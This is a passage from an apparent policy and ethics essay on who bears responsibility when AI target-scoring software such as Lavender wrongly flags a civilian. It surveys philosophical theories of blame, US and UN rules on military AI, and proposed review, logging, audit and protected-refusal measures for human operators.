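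An army could set a lax standard and then call every death within it blameless. Simpson and Müller would reply that the standard is moral, so an army cannot set it as it likes, and that the risks must be shared fairly. The plumber gained nothing from the scoring, unlike the patients, who gain some protection from malaria. An error rate of one in ten would be very hard to justify to him, especially if the army could have lowered it by spending a few more minutes on each name.

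*People are to blame for ignorance they could have avoided.* Thompson holds that ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An oil executive is to blame if they should have known that workers under pressure to finish quickly were likely to skip safety checks, even if they did not foresee which crew would skip which check. This is the best answer to the claim that nobody could have foreseen the harm. A commander who allows 20 seconds per name should expect reviewers to miss things, even if the commander doesn't understand how the software works.

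But ignorance is avoidable only if the person had a reason to ask and a way to find out. The commander could have ordered a test of the software. The corporal could have asked for the error rate, but might not have received an answer. It is also debatable how much blame a small omission deserves when five people die as a result.

*Somebody can accept responsibility in advance.* In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing agrees to answer for whatever the machines do. This partly meets Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to punish officers for what they could not control, because a general who volunteered has less cause to complain. A corporal's agreement would mean much less, since corporals are seldom free to refuse.

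Accepting blame does not give anyone more control over the machine, though, and the person who volunteers to accept it may suffer no consequences. Thompson observes that leaders who "take responsibility" in political organisations typically suffer few consequences, and that the search for others at fault often stops there. Kiener (2022), in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?*, defends the more modest claim that people can, before or after the harm, make themselves *answerable*, meaning obliged to explain and justify what they did.

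*Several people can each be fully responsible.* Kiener's later article, *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. It uses the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck and no fault of his own. It would still be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation because he caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. By the same reasoning, the engineer, the commander and the corporal could all owe the plumber's relatives an explanation, and none could avoid it by pointing to the others.

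This would meet Sparrow's demand that relatives learn who was responsible and why. But someone can be answerable without being to blame, so the theory leaves open who deserves punishment. Kiener also acknowledges that having so many answerable people is difficult to deal with in practice. If each gives the relatives a short, sincere account of having followed procedure, the relatives may be no closer to knowing what went wrong.

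### Acting last and having control

The person who acts last is the easiest to identify, but often had little control over the mistake. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon remains open to blame because nothing would have happened without that last human decision. This is plausible if the same person also decided where and how to use the weapon. In the plumber's case, the last human decision belongs to somebody who knew almost nothing about him:

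| Order of acting | Person | What they could have done about the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engineer | Measured the error rate and reported it |
| 2 | Commander | Tested the scores, raised the threshold or allowed longer reviews |
| 3 | Corporal | Questioned the flag or asked for an older recording of the fighter |
| 4 | Pilot | Very little, having only a location and an order |

Blaming the pilot most would create the moral crumple zone that Elish described. The corporal is a harder case because a review is supposed to give the reviewer some control. *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people who oversee AI systems, argues that limiting an overseer's options weakens their responsibility and can make them a scapegoat. In one version of its experiment, the software left only one action available. An order to accept every score of 80 or above limits the corporal in much the same way, although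 the study's simulated AI was always right.

### Whether the operator should refuse

Thompson points out that officials who say they "had no choice" usually mean that they disliked the choices they had. The corporal could refuse the whole job, but might face punishment, and another corporal would probably approve the same names that afternoon. These facts reduce the corporal's blame for staying but do not remove it, since "somebody else would have done it" is no better an excuse for a corporal than for anyone else.

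The corporal risks less with a smaller refusal, such as asking for another minute or recording that the check covered only the sex of the phone's user. That record would warn anyone later in the process who might rely on the approval. Even a corporal who cannot stop the strike can usually avoid claiming to have verified something that nobody has checked.

The corporal would struggle to work out the error rate alone, because reviewers rarely learn what happened to the people they approved. Even if the corporal learned the truth about 20 of them, software that was wrong 10% of the time would have about a one in eight chance of being right about all 20. The officers who described Lavender said they knew about the 10%, so they did not have this excuse. They still could not tell which names were wrong, but they had good reason to want a better check than listening for a man's voice.

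In a footnote, Simpson and Müller raise the controversial possibility that low-ranking soldiers are sometimes justified in following unjust orders, because an army divides moral work between ranks. This could protect a corporal who reasonably believes that others will examine the evidence, but it offers much less protection if he knows that nobody else will. A reviewer's moral position can therefore depend as much on knowing what happens after the approval as on knowing how the software works.

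### Judgment with systems that nobody can fully explain

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that people can use opaque AI systems responsibly if they have good judgment and know enough about what the systems can do. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who learns to read an animal's behaviour without seeing into its mind. In one example, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, but a human looks at the video, sees no weapon and prevents a tragedy.

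That example works because the video lets the human see the mistake. A reviewer with only phone records can't check in a comparable way, and a handler who never found out whether the animal had been right would learn little about the animal. Judgment may therefore be more useful to the commander deciding whether to use the software at all. Wood and Rebera say that the default should be not to deploy an opaque system, and that a commander who lacks a minimal understanding of one ought not to use it.

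They also treat judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload can use up. A commander facing attacks on several fronts might responsibly hand some tasks to an opaque system to keep enough judgment for the rest. This defence is reasonable when the enemy causes the overload, as with a wave of incoming missiles, but weaker when an army overloads itself by deciding to attack tens of thousands of low-ranking people in their homes.

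### Where philosophers still disagree

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate between *fatalists*, who think nobody can close the gap, and *deflationists*, who think existing institutions can cope with it, with various proposals in between. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, think the participants often talk past each other because they start from different theories of responsibility. The underlying question is whether being responsible depends on the practice of holding people responsible. If it doesn't, no rule can make the corporal blameworthy for something the corporal could not control. If it does, a society has more freedom to decide what commanders must answer for.

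They also disagree about what the relatives are owed. Under Kiener's theory, everyone involved would fulfill an important duty to the plumber's relatives by giving them a full and honest explanation, even if nobody was at fault. Sparrow holds that being responsible also means deserving blame and punishment, so an explanation from people who deserved neither would not be enough.

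## Rules and working practices proposed to fix responsibility

An honest explanation to the plumber's relatives would have to cover who chose the threshold, who allowed only 20 seconds for the review and what the corporal saw. A government can require its army to settle and record these details before a strike. But most of the rules governments have discussed concern weapons that fire by themselves, not software that gives a person a name to approve.

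### Which rules cover software that only recommends

| Instrument | Legal force | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the Pentagon, which can change it | Apparently only as part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration on military AI (2023) | Voluntary | Yes |
| UN draft text on autonomous weapons | Not adopted | No |
| US House defence bill, section 1524 | Proposed | Yes, if it materially influences the use of force |
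| US Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Proposed | Yes, if the military uses it in targeting |

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also applies to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, though some of these weapons identify possible targets for the operator. But a database that scores phone users need not be part of a weapon, and a name may stay on a list for weeks before anyone assigns an aircraft to it. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House clause would extend the directive to target selection and mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big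 change", which suggests that the directive does not cover those activities now.

The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023. Human Rights Watch warned in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had "apparently removed" the human-judgment requirement. The memo may just not have mentioned the requirement, since press reports in July and September still described it as current policy. This uncertainty supports the argument of a critic, Tsotniashvili, who told Small Wars Journal (2026) that the executive branch can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise such directives without asking Congress.

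In 2023 the US government also launched a Political Declaration on military AI (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). It covers military AI in general, including systems like Lavender, but nobody can enforce it. Countries that endorse it agree that they should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". Experiments give some support to training, but even a well-trained corporal could not have known from the file that the fighter had sold his phone.

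The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. Its expert group has been drafting a text on weapons that can select and engage a target without human intervention. The 2025 version called for measures against automation bias. These would help people who review target lists, but the text does not apply to their work because their approval counts as human intervention.

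Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (January 2026) called the draft a good basis for negotiations but not an end in itself. When the CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva that November, they could not agree to start negotiating (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). They decide by consensus, so a single state can block the rest. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The states instead agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it would be binding. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

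Separate informal UN exchanges in June dealt with military AI more broadly. Human Rights Watch's briefing for them, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), covers decisions about whom to target. The exchanges are a more natural place to discuss scoring software, but they are even further from producing a treaty.

The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommends limits on the kinds of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. A ban on machines that attack people would not have affected Lavender as the Israeli officers described it, since a person approved each name. The organisation says that software that gives advice should support human judgment, not replace it, but an army could claim that a 20-second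 review meets that standard. The limit on scale would have more effect if states also applied it to target lists, as a cap on approvals.

### The September hearing and the bills in Congress

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, discussed nominal human approval at its hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Mysyshyn said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and that she doubted a person supervising several systems could spot a bad recommendation in time. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to establish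 afterwards whether anybody exercised real judgment.

Joseph Chapa, a former military officer who studies ethics, argued that lawmakers should focus less on how autonomous a system is and more on whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions. Those questions suit phone-scoring software better, because it cannot fire on its own but can still supply the wrong name. Chapa also warned that a small change in the input can greatly change a statistical system's output.

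The other two witnesses came from Human Rights Watch and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. No witness represented the Pentagon or a company that makes targeting software, so the main defence of faster targeting came from elsewhere.

The main proposals in Congress predated the hearing. On 17 July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that the act would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source for the first five years. Several senators had introduced bills in May and June, and parts of those bills went into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill.

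Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the texts. The Senate version requires that commanders and operators keep "ultimate human responsibility", which includes understanding the circumstances and being able to supervise or stop the use of force. It would also require training personnel to question, override or disengage a system. The House version requires the Pentagon to write rules on responsibility, traceability and human intervention for software that recommends targets. None of the texts specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. An army could therefore argue that it already complies because a corporal with 20 seconds and a "reject" button can intervene.

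The two chambers must agree on one text, which they usually do in December or January. Just Security said it was highly likely that some safeguards would survive, while the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the Senate provisions' path uncertain.

Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) goes much further, calling on companies and states to stop supplying AI for military "kill chains". That would remove the software's mistakes, but not human mistakes like those behind the Takhar strike.

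### When slower review costs lives

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, defended speed before the House Armed Services Committee in May, saying Maven had cut the time needed to coordinate targeting in the Middle East from weeks to hours (Stanley, 2026). Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told ABC 17 News that AI is "exponentially increasing" the speed at which commanders must observe, decide and act. The side that does this faster has an advantage. General Joseph Votel, former head of US Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can search far more data than people can.

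If a strike is delayed, soldiers under fire can die, as can people in a town that a rocket crew is about to attack. Delay can also lead to the wrong person being killed, because a phone may change hands between the review and the strike, or a family may move into a house after an analyst has checked it.

How much delay is justified depends on what the target is likely to do in the meantime. Suppose an army reviews 100 flagged men, ten of whom are civilians, and each strike on a wrong man kills five civilians, as in the plumber's case. A longer review that caught half the mistakes would spare 25 people. If the review delayed every strike by a day, the 90 fighters would have to kill 25 people that day to cancel the benefit, or more than one for every four fighters. A rocket crew might well kill at that rate, but low-ranking men asleep at home almost never would.

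An army can also check whether a man belongs to an armed group separately from who is holding the phone and who is in the house. Membership seldom changes from one hour to the next, so analysts can usually investigate it before the operation becomes urgent. The other two facts can change in minutes, so somebody has to check them quickly, just before the attack.

The House bill exempts missile defence, where a crew may have only a minute to decide. The exemption is reasonable, but it would seem to cover the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. The remedy in that case was to fix the computer's criteria beforehand rather than lengthen the review.

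### Six working measures

Armies could adopt more specific measures without waiting for a treaty. Each would address a different failure and make a particular person or office answer for it:

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Who would answer |
|---|---|---|
| A named commander signs for the threshold | Nobody answers for the setting that puts people on the list | That commander |
| A second source independent of the phone data | The phone has a new user, or the user's habits have an innocent explanation | The officer who certifies the source |
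| A minimum review time or a cap on approvals | Reviews are too short to find mistakes | The commander who sets the workload |
| A log of what the operator saw | Investigators cannot reconstruct the decision | The unit running the software |
| Protected refusal | Superiors ignore or punish objections | The superior who overrules the objection |
| Audits of accepted and rejected flags | The error rate is unknown or out of date | The auditors for the figure, the commander for acting on it |

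The commander would sign a record of the threshold, the measured error rate and the date of the test. This would take almost no time per strike, because one decision covers the whole list. Changing the threshold would take much longer, because the old error rate would no longer apply and analysts would have to check a new sample. If checking one person properly takes two hours, a sample of 300 would occupy ten analysts for seven or eight working days. A commander who wanted more targets that night would have to sign for an untested list.

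U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, comes close to this. It would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or "class of engagements", and such a class could be everyone above a certain score. The Senate defence bill provides only for a clear and accountable chain of command, which is weaker because a chain contains many people. No experiment has tested whether a signature makes targeting more careful, and the hiring study that Romeo and Conti reviewed gives little reason to expect it. The better argument for a signature is that a commander who has signed for a 10% error rate cannot later deny knowing about it.

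Requiring an independent second source is the measure most likely to catch mistakes, but it is also the slowest. An army may need days to reach an informant or get a camera near a house, and some targets will escape. The House bill's "non-AI source" is not necessarily independent, because a human analyst's reading of the same call records might qualify, much as two sets of NSA data reportedly satisfied the earlier American two-source rule. A better rule would require evidence that does not depend on who is using the phone, such as a confirmed photograph of the man or reliable information about his job.

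Longer reviews need more staff, but they need not slow a campaign much. Just Security cites a Pentagon declaration that the chatbot Grok contributed to work in Maven that sent more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. The following figures show how many people would have had to be on duty around the clock to review that many targets in that time:

| Review time per target | Total reviewer time | Reviewers on duty |
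|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 11 hours | 1 |
| 5 minutes | 167 hours | 2 |
| 30 minutes | 1,000 hours | 11 |
| 2 hours | 4,000 hours | 42 |

Even 42 people on duty, or 126 over three daily shifts, is modest for a large air campaign, though that many qualified analysts could be hard to find. The experiments suggest that extra time helps only if reviewers have something more to check, so a minimum review time is of little use without a second source. A reviewer can also wait out the five minutes without looking at the file. A daily cap on approvals is harder to evade and protects reviewers from demands for more targets, but it could block an urgent one. An emergency exception would need its own signature, or commanders would soon use it routinely.

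Software can save a log automatically, so logging barely delays a strike. The Vincennes inquiry used the ship's recordings to correct the crew's account, and nobody has published anything comparable for the Maven strikes. Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions, but Just Security notes that the bills give little guidance on what those records should contain.

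A badly designed log could make the blame less fair. If it records that a corporal approved a man as a target after 20 seconds, but not the quota or the order to accept every score of 80 or above, the corporal will look careless and the commander will not appear in it. The order, the workload and the threshold therefore belong in the same file as the operator's approval.

Protected refusal would let an operator reject or pass on a flag without punishment. A superior could still go ahead, but would have to record the reason and take over responsibility for the identification. If operators objected to 5% of 1,000 names and each objection took a superior ten minutes, this would add just over eight hours of work. Under the Senate's training clause, people would learn how to override a system, but training does not stop a superior from shouting at them for doing so. The evidence that pressure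 matters is testimony, including that of the former JSOC operator whose superiors dismissed objections. No study shows that protection would have prevented a wrongful strike. Protection would help an operator who has seen a warning in the file but do little for one who has no reason to doubt the name.

Audits need not delay any strike if separate staff carry them out. They have to cover both rejected and accepted flags. Suppose software flags 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and reviewers reject 30 flags, 20 on civilians and 10 on fighters. The other 80 civilians are among the 970 people whose flags the reviewers accepted. An audit of the rejections alone would show that most were correct. Auditors would find that the review had missed four in five of the software's mistakes only if they also sampled the accepted flags. A commander also needs to know that the reviewers wrongly rejected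 the flags on ten fighters.

The auditors also need evidence beyond the phone records, or they will repeat the reviewers' mistakes. The Israeli army's reported check of Lavender suggests that an audit is possible during a war, but auditors must first define a correct flag more strictly than "affiliation with Hamas". A more useful comparison is in Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, which would require the defense secretary to show that a system made no more errors than trained human operators before waiving the bill's ban on autonomous weapons that use lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Applying that test to target lists would mean auditing the human analysts too, and the Pentagon has cut most of the civilian harm staff who might have helped.
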